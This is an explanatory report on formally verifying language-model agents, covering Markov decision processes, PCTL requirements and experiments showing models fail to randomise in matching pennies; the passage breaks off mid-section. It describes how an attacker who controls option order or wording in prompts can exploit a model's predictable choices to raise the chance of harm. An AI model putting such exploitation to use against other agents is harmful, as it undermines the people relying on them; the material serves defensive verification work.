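# Specifying and checking the strategic behaviour of language-model agents with random outputs

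## How an agent's possible runs are modelled and how properties of them are stated

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Its most common form is model checking. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with moves between them, writes the requirement as a logical formula, and runs an algorithm that decides whether the description satisfies the formula. Probabilistic model checking does the same for systems that behave partly at random, such as a network protocol that sometimes loses messages. Its requirements contain numbers. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* gives the example of an airbag whose probability of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds must be at most one in a million.

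These methods have only recently been applied to agents driven by language models. Such an agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The model produces text, and the program reads an action from it (such as a database query, a refund or an email), carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Two runs from the same request can take different actions, so a proof that one run did no harm does not show that the next will be harmless. A useful guarantee has to cover the whole set of runs the agent could produce. If the agent deals with a customer, an attacker or another agent, the guarantee also has to cover what they might do.

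Few studies address probabilistic requirements for stochastic language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents, and credited only one with addressing such requirements. The count is rough, because the team's own check found 11 papers that the review should have included but didn't, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that such work is scarce.

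### From one prompt to a tree of runs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A component called the decoder then picks one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four candidates: looking up the order (score 2.5, probability 0.637), escalating the case (1.35, 0.202), asking a clarifying question (1.0, 0.142) and denying the request (−1.0, 0.019). A greedy decoder always picks the candidate with the highest score, while a sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so with sampling about one run in fifty opens with a denial.

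The decoder divides every score by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. In the toy case, the chance of a denial is about one in a thousand at temperature 0.5 and about one in thirteen at temperature 2.

The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the possible next tokens given everything before them. The possible runs form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each node is the text so far, and each branch is a possible next token with its probability. A run is one path down the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. The tree grows very quickly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

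Most of these branches don't matter, because replies with different wording can have the same effect. But a few different tokens can turn a call that looks up an order into one that escalates a dispute, or widen a database query from active accounts to active and pending ones. The program then executes a different action and feeds a different result into the next round. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a token loop nested inside an agent loop, which explains why a small random difference matters more in an agent than in a chatbot.

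The decoder's random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed, model weights, starting text and numerical environment, the model therefore generates the same tokens every time. This follows by induction. Equal texts give equal probabilities, equal probabilities and equal random draws give the same token, and appending that token keeps the texts equal. However, an agent's runs can still differ under a fixed seed if a web page it reads changes or an external service it calls times out.

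Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, does not guarantee that a prompt always gives the same output. The tokens can differ depending on whether the server processes the prompt alone or in a batch with other requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to floating-point arithmetic, in which adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Fast software chooses the order based on the shape of the computation, which changes with the batch. The resulting difference is in the last bit of a token's score, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, it can change which one is chosen, and all later tokens can then differ too.

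### Three things called nondeterminism

Writers on agents use the word "nondeterminism" for at least three different situations, and a proof has to treat each one differently.

Known randomness is the sampling just described. Anyone who can see the model's scores can calculate the probability of each branch and, if the tree is small enough to enumerate, the probability of any outcome. These probabilities are known only approximately. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of GPU, with different models, prompts and batch sizes, and found that they varied from run to run by enough to significantly affect the text generated at temperatures above zero. Models that put nearly all their probability on one token were less affected.

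When a probability is unknown, the event presumably has a stable frequency, but nobody knows what it is. Examples are how often the customer database times out and how often a commercial model that returns only text, without scores, escalates. An analyst can estimate these frequencies from records, but any errors in the estimates carry over into the final guarantee.

Unresolved choice is different because the analyst assigns no probabilities to the options. *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, 2014), a tutorial on a widely used model checker, lists the usual sources: the order in which parallel components take their turns, design parameters left open within a range, and environments that might contain an adversary. A proof must then hold for every way of making the choice. In formal methods, "nondeterminism" on its own means only this kind of choice, whereas papers on the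 reproducibility of language models use the word for the numerical drift described in the previous paragraphs.

Mixing the three up leads to wrong guarantees. If an attacker has two options and the analyst gives each a probability of one half, the resulting average guarantees nothing against an attacker who always takes the worse option. The opposite mistake, treating every token the model might sample as an unresolved choice, is safer but too strict. A billion-to-one output then counts as much as a likely one, so many requirements fail even though the agent would almost never breach them. When a probability is unknown, an analyst may use an estimate as if it were exact, or may let the probability range over an interval and require a proof for every value in it.

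### Markov chains, decision processes and strategies

The basic model of known randomness is the Markov chain. It has a set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities of the moves out of each state add up to 1. Labels record which facts hold in each state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state, without specifying how that choice is made. Kwiatkowska and Parker define it by a finite set of states S, an initial state, a finite set of actions A, a labelling, and a function δ that takes a state and an action available there and returns a probability distribution over next states. Once an action is chosen, the next state is drawn at random from that distribution.

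A strategy is a rule that maps the history so far (the finite path of states and actions) to a probability distribution over the actions available in the last state. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, and a mixed strategy picks among actions at random with set probabilities. Fixing a strategy resolves every choice of action and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Strictly speaking, the states of that chain are whole histories, so there are infinitely many, but for a memoryless strategy we can merge histories that end in the same state, which leaves only states of the original MDP.

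Suppose a company has a records agent that updates customer records. The numbers here are fictional. The agent starts each job in the state *working*, from which it reaches *done* with probability 0.9 and *error* with probability 0.1. In *error*, it can either retry or ask a person. Retrying leads back to *working* with probability 0.8 and to *damage*, a corrupted record, with probability 0.2. Asking a person leads to *done* with probability 0.95 and to *damage* with probability 0.05. *Done* and *damage* are final states.

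How likely is damage? Let w be the probability of ever reaching *damage* from *working*, and e the same probability from *error*. If the agent always retries, each of the two is a weighted average over the next step:

w = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · e

e = 0.8 · w + 0.2 · 1

Substituting the top equation into the bottom one gives e = 0.08e + 0.2, so e = 0.2 / 0.92 ≈ 0.217, and w ≈ 0.0217. A run can return from *error* to *working* any number of times, and the two equations account for all these returns at once.

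The 0 that multiplies 0.9 is the probability of reaching the target from *done*. The equation for that state can't determine this value, because the agent never leaves *done* and the equation is just d = d, which any number solves. Model checkers therefore first search the graph for states from which reaching the target is impossible or certain. They set the probabilities for those states to 0 or 1, and solve equations only for the rest.

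If the agent always asks a person, the loop disappears, so e = 0.05 and w = 0.005. If it tosses a fair coin each time it enters *error*, then e = 0.5(0.8w + 0.2) + 0.5 · 0.05, which gives e ≈ 0.130 and w ≈ 0.0130.

| Rule in the error state | Damage, from working | Damage, from error | Done, from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 0.0217 | 0.217 | 0.783 |
| Retry or ask, 0.5 each | 0.0130 | 0.130 | 0.870 |
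| Always ask | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

The coin-tossing rule gives a value slightly below 0.0134, the midpoint of the other two, because an agent that retries and meets a second error tosses again and may ask a person this time. If the agent tossed once at the start of the job and kept to the result, the value would be exactly 0.0134. A language model that samples its decision in *error* is playing a mixed strategy of this kind, even if nobody chose the probabilities. How models mix their choices in practice has to be found by experiment.

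Now leave the choice open. The worst case over all strategies satisfies e = max(0.8w + 0.2, 0.05), where the larger term is the action that does more harm. For the probability of reaching a state, Kwiatkowska and Parker note, some memoryless strategy without any randomisation always attains the optimum. Here that leaves two candidates, and the table already holds both: whatever the agent does in *error*, the probability of damage from the start lies between 0.005 and 0.0217. (Deadlines spoil this convenience. For "reach the target within k steps" the best strategy may have to count steps.)

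Larger models need a method that does not list the strategies. One is value iteration, which starts every unknown at zero and applies the equations repeatedly. For the records agent, the successive values of e are 0.2, 0.2, 0.216, 0.216 and 0.21728, approaching 0.2174. The same family of methods can handle very large models. Kwiatkowska reports a case study of the FireWire bus protocol whose largest model had 170 million states.

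Such numbers can be used for verification, which checks that a requirement holds under every strategy, or for strategy synthesis, which looks for one strategy under which it holds. If the requirement is that damage has probability at most 0.01, verification fails because always retrying gives 0.0217, but synthesis returns "always ask". The calculation is nearly the same in both cases, but verification suits an auditor who does not control the agent, while synthesis suits the engineer who does. When several agents have conflicting goals, ATL and its probabilistic form PATL are separate logics for expressing what some of them can bring about whatever the others do.

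### Formulas about a tree

Requirements so far have been in English, which a model checker cannot process, so they need to be written in a temporal logic. Temporal logics share a few operators: X for "in the next state", F for "eventually", G for "always from here on", and U for "until". The formula a U b means that b eventually holds and a holds at every step before that.

Linear-time logics apply these operators to a single run, while branching-time logics apply them at a state and concern the whole tree of runs that continue from it. The oldest branching-time logic in common use is computation tree logic (CTL), which puts A ("on all continuations") or E ("on some continuation") in front of each operator. For the records agent with both actions open, EF damage holds at *working* because some continuation ends in damage. AG(error → EF done) also holds there, which means that from every error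 state the agent could reach, there is still some way to finish.

CTL ignores probability, which gives odd results for random systems. For example, AF(done ∨ damage) requires every run to eventually end in done or damage. If the agent retries, this formula is false because one run goes from *working* to *error* and back forever, even though that run has probability zero. Each lap has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so even ten laps in a row have a probability of only about one in a hundred billion.

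Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published the standard repair in 1994. Their probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, replaces A and E by an operator P with a bound. P≥p[ψ] holds at a state if the runs that start there satisfy ψ with probability at least p, and the bound may equally be ≤, < or >. The grammar has two layers:

state formulas: φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P~p[ψ]

path formulas: ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

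Here a is a label such as *error*, ~ is one of the four comparisons, and U≤k is "until" with a deadline of k steps. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is shorthand for true U φ, and "always φ" means that "eventually not φ" is false. Kwiatkowska gives the example send → P≥0.95[true U≤10 deliver], which means that if a message has been sent, it arrives within ten steps with probability at least 0.95. The awkward requirement from the previous paragraph becomes P≥1[F(done ∨ damage)], and it holds.

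In a Markov chain, ψ has a single probability to compare with the bound p. In an MDP, its probability depends on the strategy, and by convention P≥p[ψ] holds only if every strategy meets the bound. The checker therefore computes the minimum probability for a lower bound and the maximum for an upper bound.

### Promises that must hold at every point

Because P[...] is itself a state formula, it can appear inside another P, and this is what branching time adds for an agent's owner. Consider the records agent under the rule "always retry", and two requirements:

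P≥0.97[F done]

P≥1[G(error → P≥0.9[F done])]

The shorter formula requires the chance of finishing a job to be at least 0.97. It holds at *working*, where the chance is 1 − 0.0217 ≈ 0.978. The longer formula requires that, with probability 1, whenever the agent is in *error*, its chance of finishing from there is at least 0.9.

A model checker evaluates the longer formula from the inside out. It first computes the probability of F done at each state, which is 0.978 at *working*, 0.783 at *error*, 1 at *done* and 0 at *damage*. It then marks the states where this probability is at least 0.9, which are *working* and *done*. The implication "error → marked" is false only at *error*; it is true at *damage* because *damage* is not an error state. Finally, the checker computes the probability of never visiting a state where the implication is false. From *working* this is 0.9, since one run in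 ten reaches *error*, and the formula fails because it requires 1. Under "always ask", the probability of finishing from *error* is 0.95, and both requirements hold. Under the fair coin it is 0.870, and the longer formula fails.

Out of a thousand jobs under "always retry", about 978 finish properly. Nine hundred of those never meet an error. Of the hundred jobs that do, about 78 finish and 22 corrupt a record. A dashboard showing a success rate of 97.8 percent would be accurate, but it would not show that the agent handles errors badly. The success rate can even improve without any change in how the agent handles errors. If better software cut the error rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and the agent still always retried, the probability of damage from the start would fall to 0.002, lower than under "always ask" at the old error rate, but the probability of damage from *error* would still be 0.202.

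Adding a probability bound to a linear-time requirement does not catch this. The formula P≥0.97[G(error → F done)] requires that in at least 97 percent of runs, every error is eventually followed by completion. Under "always retry", the probability of meeting this requirement is again 0.978, despite the formula's similarity to the nested one, because the nine hundred jobs without errors meet it trivially.

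The number missing from the dashboard can be found in the logs by separating the jobs with an error from the rest. This is easy to think of in a model with four states, but harder in one with thousands. A nested formula makes the checker look at every state that matches the description, including those nobody had in mind. However, Kwiatkowska and Parker's tutorial leaves nested formulas out of the strategy-synthesis problem because branching-time logics make it harder, and methods for whole PCTL formulas are a separate subject.

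### The Markov assumption

Everything above assumes that the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. This assumption can easily fail for a language-model agent, because each step depends on the model's whole context, including the record of its past mistakes.

Putting everything into the state would make the premise true, but the tree would stay as large as before. Hydari and Iqbal define an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation history, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the condition of the environment, including the clock and the contents of the database. This state and the decoder settings fix the distribution of the next output, apart from the batch effects described earlier. But a state that includes the full history never occurs twice, so there are no loops to solve for and no repeated visits from which to estimate a frequency.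 Dantas and colleagues put the branching at about 100,000 tokens per step and conclude that exhaustively checking the tree is infeasible.

So practical models use an abstraction, which maps the full text history to a small set of states, such as the records agent's four. Giving *working* a single error probability of 0.1 makes the empirical claim that every history mapped to that state leads to an error with that probability, whether the job is fresh or its transcript already contains two failed attempts. There are reasons to doubt such claims. In their position paper *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue that an agent that has followed a dialogue protocol so far may not follow it later, and that its behaviour depends on how the conversation has gone. They do not measure this, but the mechanism is hardly in dispute,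 since the earlier text is part of the model's input.

Suppose a fresh job meets an error with probability 0.1, as before, but a job that has already had one error meets another with probability 0.5, perhaps because the failed attempt in the transcript misleads the model. The agent always retries. Let v be the probability of damage from *working* after an earlier error, and e the probability of damage from the error state. Then v = 0.5e and e = 0.8v + 0.2, so e ≈ 0.333, and the probability of damage from the start is 0.0333, compared with 0.0217 in the four-state chain. The probability of finishing drops to 0.967, so the agent does not satisfy the requirement P≥0.97[F done], which the checker had approved.

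Suppose next that an analyst sees only the four states and estimates the error rate from a large number of these runs. Pooling fresh and second attempts gives a rate of about 0.147. With this rate, the four-state chain correctly predicts a 0.0333 probability of damage from the start, but it predicts 0.227 from *error*, where the true value is 0.333. Comparing the model's overall damage rate with the observed one would therefore not reveal the mistake, yet a nested requirement that depends on the value at *error* would be judged using a probability about a third too low.

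In this example, the premise holds again if we split *working* into two states, one for jobs with no error so far and one for jobs with an earlier error, giving five states in total. Each further fact that the state has to record can double the number of states, and nobody can tell in advance which facts the model's behaviour depends on. An analyst can at least test the facts that seem likely to matter, by comparing how often the agent errs after different histories that the abstraction maps to the same state.

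The worst case over all strategies already covers part of the history dependence, because a strategy may depend on the entire past. If the 0.1, the 0.8 and the other probabilities in the MDP describe only the database and the people the agent consults, and the language model decides only whether to retry or ask, then the probability of damage from the start is at most 0.0217, however that decision depends on the transcript. The bound does not cover the transcript's effect on the quality of the model's own work, and in the records agent the 0.1 largely measures that quality.

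## How language models choose in a game that rewards randomising

To verify an agent that plays a mixed strategy, one needs to know how likely it is to choose each action. A game in which predictable players lose is a good place to measure these probabilities, because game theory specifies exactly how often a player should choose each action. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models on one such game, asymmetric matching pennies, and then on a simpler task in which the prompt states the probabilities.

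### The game and its equilibrium

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them not to match. Each cell below gives Row's prize and then Column's. The base prize is u, and k multiplies Row's prize when the players choose Top and Left.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
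|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If Row always plays Top, Column does better with Right. Row then does better with Bottom, which makes Left better for Column, which makes Top better for Row again. The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, but it requires both players to randomise.

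Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Column's average earnings are:

Left: p · u + (1 − p) · 2u = (2 − p)u

Right: p · 2u + (1 − p) · u = (1 + p)u

Column is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which gives p = 1/2. Row's average earnings are:

Top: q · ku + (1 − q) · u = (1 + (k − 1)q)u

Bottom: q · u + (1 − q) · 2u = (2 − q)u

These are equal when kq = 1, so q = 1/k.

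A bigger prize for Top only makes Column play Left less often; it doesn't change how often Row should play Top. If Row played Top more often to get the prize, Column would move to Right and Row would rarely collect it. With p = 1/2, Column averages 1.5u whatever it does. A probabilistic strategic logic can express this guarantee if it also covers expected rewards. Play in this game therefore shows whether players work out the equilibrium or follow their own prize.

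### How Foster tested the models

Foster ran three open-weight models on local hardware (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and used three commercial models through their makers' interfaces (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles with k at 2, 4 and 8 and with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The open-weight models were tested both answering immediately with a single letter and answering after written reasoning. The commercial models always reasoned before answering.

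The prompt describes a one-time choice against "another participant" and lists what both players earn in every outcome. It doesn't mention randomising or tell the model to maximise its earnings. The model makes each decision in a new conversation.

The prompts use neutral letters in place of Top, Bottom, Left and Right. Language models are known to favour some letters and some positions in a list, so Foster wrote 12 variants of each prompt, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters in a pair to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions. Each open-weight model gave 40 valid replies per variant, and each commercial model gave 10. A model that really randomises should choose Top about equally often in all 12 variants.

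### The models followed their own prize

With reasoning on and k at 8, each of the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who devised this version of the game, found in 2001 that human players chose Top 96 percent of the time.

When playing as Column, the models should have reduced how often they chose Left to 25 percent at k = 4 and 12.5 percent at k = 8. Haiku came closest, choosing it 19.4 and 16.7 percent of the time. Gemini never chose Left at either value of k, while Nemotron chose it 47 percent of the time at both. Foster tested each of the 24 combinations of model, role and k (4 or 8) against the equilibrium and rejected the equilibrium in all of them.

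The models understood the game. Foster read 68 of the replies in full. All 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but chose Top, explaining, "But since I have to pick one". Foster also sampled 20 of Haiku's replies as Column, ten choosing Left and ten choosing Right. In all 20, Haiku computed a mix, though not always correctly. It chose Right because that action had the larger weight in the mix, and broke the tie in favour of Left because the two players would earn more jointly. Haiku's near-equilibrium share of Left therefore seems to depend on which of these two arguments it happened to reach.

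Gemini's replies show a different pattern. In most of the sampled replies as Row, Gemini judged that Column would play Left more than 1/k of the time, which makes Top the better choice. In all of those as Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize and chose Right. These can't both be good predictions about the same kind of opponent, because Row should play Bottom against a Column player who always chooses Right.

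### A share of one half can hide a player who never mixes

At k = 2, the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438, Qwen in 1,432, and the commercial models in 348 to 355 of 360. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. That balance alone made the models as Row choose Top almost exactly half the time, which looks like equilibrium play.

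The same pattern appears in immediate answers at higher stakes. With k at 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma as Row always chose Top when the prompt listed it first and never when it was listed second. Pooled over both orders, Gemma chose Top in exactly 50 percent of replies. A Column player who knew only this figure would expect to earn 1.5u, while one who also knew the listing order could earn 2u every time.

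The letters used to label the actions also affected the models' choices. In immediate answers, Qwen chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often under Z than under W. Foster tested whether a single choice probability could fit all 12 variants of a prompt. For immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8, Foster rejected this in 35 of 36 combinations of model, base prize, role and k.

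Reasoning removed most of this dependence when the prizes favoured one action. At k = 4 and k = 8, the variants hardly differed for five of the six models. The sixth, Nemotron, took the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies as Column, which explains why it chose Left 47 percent of the time. The finding about a common probability therefore applies mainly to models that answer without reasoning, and to reasoning models when neither action looks better.

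Two other studies found similar effects with older models. In one, *Playing games with Large language models* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025), GPT-4o-mini played one-off games of rock-paper-scissors, in which the equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third. The model played Rock between 61 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. Adding the word "randomly" to one prompt raised the rate from 75 to 90 percent. With both that word and an explanation that randomising was optimal, the model still played Rock 87 percent of the time.

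*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which are open-weight models a generation or more behind Foster's. The models played repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed mix, and answered without written reasoning. Randomising has no value against such an opponent, because the best reply is the action that earns more against its mix. The models often missed this action. They frequently gave it a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labelled B.

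The team also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read an estimate of the opponent's mix from the model's internal activations just before it chose. Playing the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. The model may not have used the information the probe extracted, but the models also earned less than they would have by playing the best reply to the estimates they stated when asked, a comparison that doesn't depend on probes. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, the gap between estimate and action largely disappeared in two-action games but returned in games with three actions. Together with Foster's reading of the replies, these results suggest that a model's stated analysis of a game is a poor predictor of what it will do.

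### Following a probability that the prompt states

A model might fail in the game because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't randomise according to the right ones. To isolate the second problem, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the model to choose one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100.

With reasoning on, the models almost always chose the letter they were told to pick with the higher probability. Gemma and Qwen did so in all 3,840 of their replies to prompts with unequal probabilities, and Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but following the instructed probabilities would have produced about 166. Telling these models to pick a letter with probability 2/3 therefore has nearly the same effect as telling them to always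 pick it.

Reasoning increased Qwen's average distance from the stated probability from 9.1 percentage points to 18.4. Raising the temperature made Qwen's immediate answers less extreme but didn't solve the problem. Gemma chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers with unequal probabilities, at every temperature Foster kept. In the game, a higher temperature moved choice frequencies towards one half, which is right for Row but wrong for Column when k is above 2.

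Yang and Zhang (2025) reported the same behaviour a year earlier in *Failure to Mix*, with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. When asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49 percent, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and they switched to "1" at 50 percent. Yang and Zhang also posed the task as a practical problem, in which a piece of genetic material matches two genes equally well and the model must assign it to one of them in proportion to earlier counts. All five models they tried worked out that they should answer gene A 40 percent of the time, but then almost never chose it.

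The cause may be how developers train these models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared models trained to follow instructions with the base models they came from. The instruction-tuned models were worse at sampling in every family the team could compare, and the gap grew with each stage of instruction training. Yet the same models could describe the distribution accurately in a single reply. This is only an association across training stages, but it fits the results of Foster and of Yang and Zhang, whose models could also name the right mix.

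### What changes when the model sees its earlier choices

All of Foster's replies so far came from separate conversations. In another version of the stated-probability task, the model made ten decisions in a row and was given a list of its earlier ones. At π = 1/2, five of the six models chose the letter named in the instruction 49 to 55 percent of the time. They did this by alternating, switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, though ten tosses of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

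At π = 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would give about 12 such sequences, so Gemma was adjusting its choices to match the target proportion. When the probabilities were unequal, the three commercial models and Nemotron kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time, with or without the history.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for several answers in one reply. When the target was 49 percent for "1", the models nearly always answered "0" first and "1" second. The frequencies averaged over many decisions came closer to the target, but an opponent who knows the previous answer can predict the next one.

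Foster varied history only in the stated-probability task, so the experiment doesn't show how a record of earlier rounds affects play in matching pennies. Sobotka and colleagues offer some evidence on repeated games. In Llama 3.1, their probes recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves much more easily than those in the middle. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and the end and deviating in between, but they did not test this.

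### A random-number tool helps the models that use it

Foster also gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt said only that the tool was available. Each model decided whether to call it, how to turn the number into a letter, and whether to follow the result.

This nearly solved the problem for stated probabilities. The models called the tool in at least 99.5 percent of decisions, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Chance alone would produce errors of about 1.3 points in the larger samples and 2.5 in the smaller ones.

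Results in the game were mixed, mostly because some models did not call the tool when they needed it. Gemma called it in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2, but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8. Gemini called it every time at k = 2 and 38 percent of the time at k = 8. Haiku called it almost always, and its play moved close to equilibrium. Nemotron called it in 94 percent of decisions at the higher values of k and mixed evenly as Row, but as Column it used the wrong mix, choosing Left 31 percent of the time at k = 8 instead of 12.5 percent.

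An older experiment, in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), used another method to separate the decision to randomise from the production of randomness. In its racing game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and must use each one once. Playing them in uniformly random order is an equilibrium. In every round, the program offered each model a randomly drawn horse, which the model could accept or ignore. The weaker models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, ignored the offer whatever the prompt said. The stronger ones, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, tended to accept it when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium.

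Against weaker opponents, however, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' habits. This is sensible because an equilibrium strategy protects a player but does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. The study ran only ten tournaments per pair of models, so it is better evidence that such differences exist than of their size. Its results are consistent with Foster's claim that random numbers do not help a model that sees no reason to use them.

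### How much an informed opponent gains

Foster estimated how much money an opponent could gain from the remaining predictability. For each exact prompt, Foster split the model's replies in half, used one half to find the opponent's best fixed action, and calculated what that action earned against the other half. The gains below are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all prizes and wordings. Both Top columns are for k = 8 with reasoning on.

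| Model | Top, no tool | Top, tool available | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

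Nemotron's 56.2 percent probably comes from its tendency to choose the first-listed action when it plays as Column. If Left is listed first and k is 8, a Row player who knows about this tendency gets 8u, compared with an equilibrium average of 1.875u.

With the tool available, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to tell apart from zero, but an opponent who knew the exact choice probabilities for each prompt might still exploit both models. Foster puts the upper bounds on that opponent's gain at about 14 percent for Haiku and 19 percent for Luna.

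The opponent doesn't need much data. Foster had ten replies per prompt from each commercial model and used half for learning. Those five replies were enough for gains of 16 to 26 percent when the models had no tool. The opponent can also apply what it learns from one copy of a model to other copies. Without the tool, two copies of Haiku playing Row at k = 8 under the same prompt made the same choice 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium.

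### Limits of the experiment

According to the prompt, the models would never meet the other player again. In a single game against a stranger, Top isn't clearly a mistake. At k = 8 it is the better choice whenever the other player's chance of choosing Left is above 12.5 percent, and one choice can't show whether a player is randomising. The equilibrium becomes the right standard when an opponent can learn from many games, as it could if a company ran thousands of copies of one model with similar prompts. However, Foster's opponent was a calculation on recorded replies, so no model played against an opponent that was learning from it. A model might adapt if it could detect that it was losing.

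The money was also hypothetical. Increasing the base prize tenfold changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. This fits the equilibrium, which doesn't depend on scale, but it also fits the simpler explanation that dollar amounts in a prompt are not an incentive. Some models may also have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. Gemini's reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 with a base prize of $100, so such descriptions may account for part of its behaviour.

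These limits affect how well the percentages apply to a real negotiation or audit. They matter less for the models' failure to follow a stated probability. Testing for that failure requires no assumptions about opponents or incentives, and Foster, and separately Yang and Zhang, found it in different models with different prompts.

### Consequences for a formal model of an agent

An engineer who models a language-model player in a Markov decision process needs probabilities for its choices. The equilibrium probabilities would be a poor starting point, because Foster's models were often more than 45 percentage points away from them. Measured frequencies are better, but they are known to hold only for the prompts tested, and the engineer has to settle before deployment on numbers that cover every wording, order and history the agent might meet. An opponent with access to the same model only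 has to learn how it responds to the current prompt, and can sometimes write part of that prompt. The opponent may therefore be able to predict choices that the engineer could not.

A single averaged probability can hide differences between jobs. Suppose that each error message the records agent receives lists two options, retrying and asking a person, in an order that stays the same throughout a job, and that the agent always takes the first. If half the jobs list retrying first, each option makes up about half the choices in the logs, and an analyst would model the choice in the *error* state as a fair coin flip. The model then gives a 0.0130 probability of damage from the start of a job. The true average is 0.0134, so the model looks accurate and would pass a requirement of at most 0.015. But the probability is 0.0217 for jobs that list retrying first, and an attacker who controls the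 order could raise it to that level for every job.

The analyst can split the *error* state by listing order, just as *working* was split by earlier errors, but there may be many features to split by. Foster varied letters, order, prize and history and found that each could change a model's choices in some setting, and ordinary business text varies in many more ways. The analyst can instead treat the decision as an unresolved choice. For the records agent, the worst-case bound of 0.0217 then also covers the effects of wording, as long as the other probabilities are right.

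If the design needs a random choice, the program around the model can make it. When the right mix is known, Foster recommends stating the distribution and supplying a random-number tool, and the models were accurate under those conditions. But a model with a tool may still not call it, as happened in most of Gemma's games. If the program draws the number and carries out the action itself, the probability in the formal model is the one the engineer wrote into the code.

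## Verifying a workflow when the model's output may be anything

An analyst who doesn't trust the measured frequencies of a model's choices can instead treat every output as an unresolved choice. The analyst then proves properties of the surrounding program that hold whatever the model returns. Such a proof doesn't establish how likely any outcome is, but it concerns ordinary software, which engineers know how to verify.

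### Proving a property for every output

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the model as a procedure with no body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The procedure's declaration specifies only the type of value it returns, an action from a fixed list, so Dafny has to prove the requirement for every action on the list.

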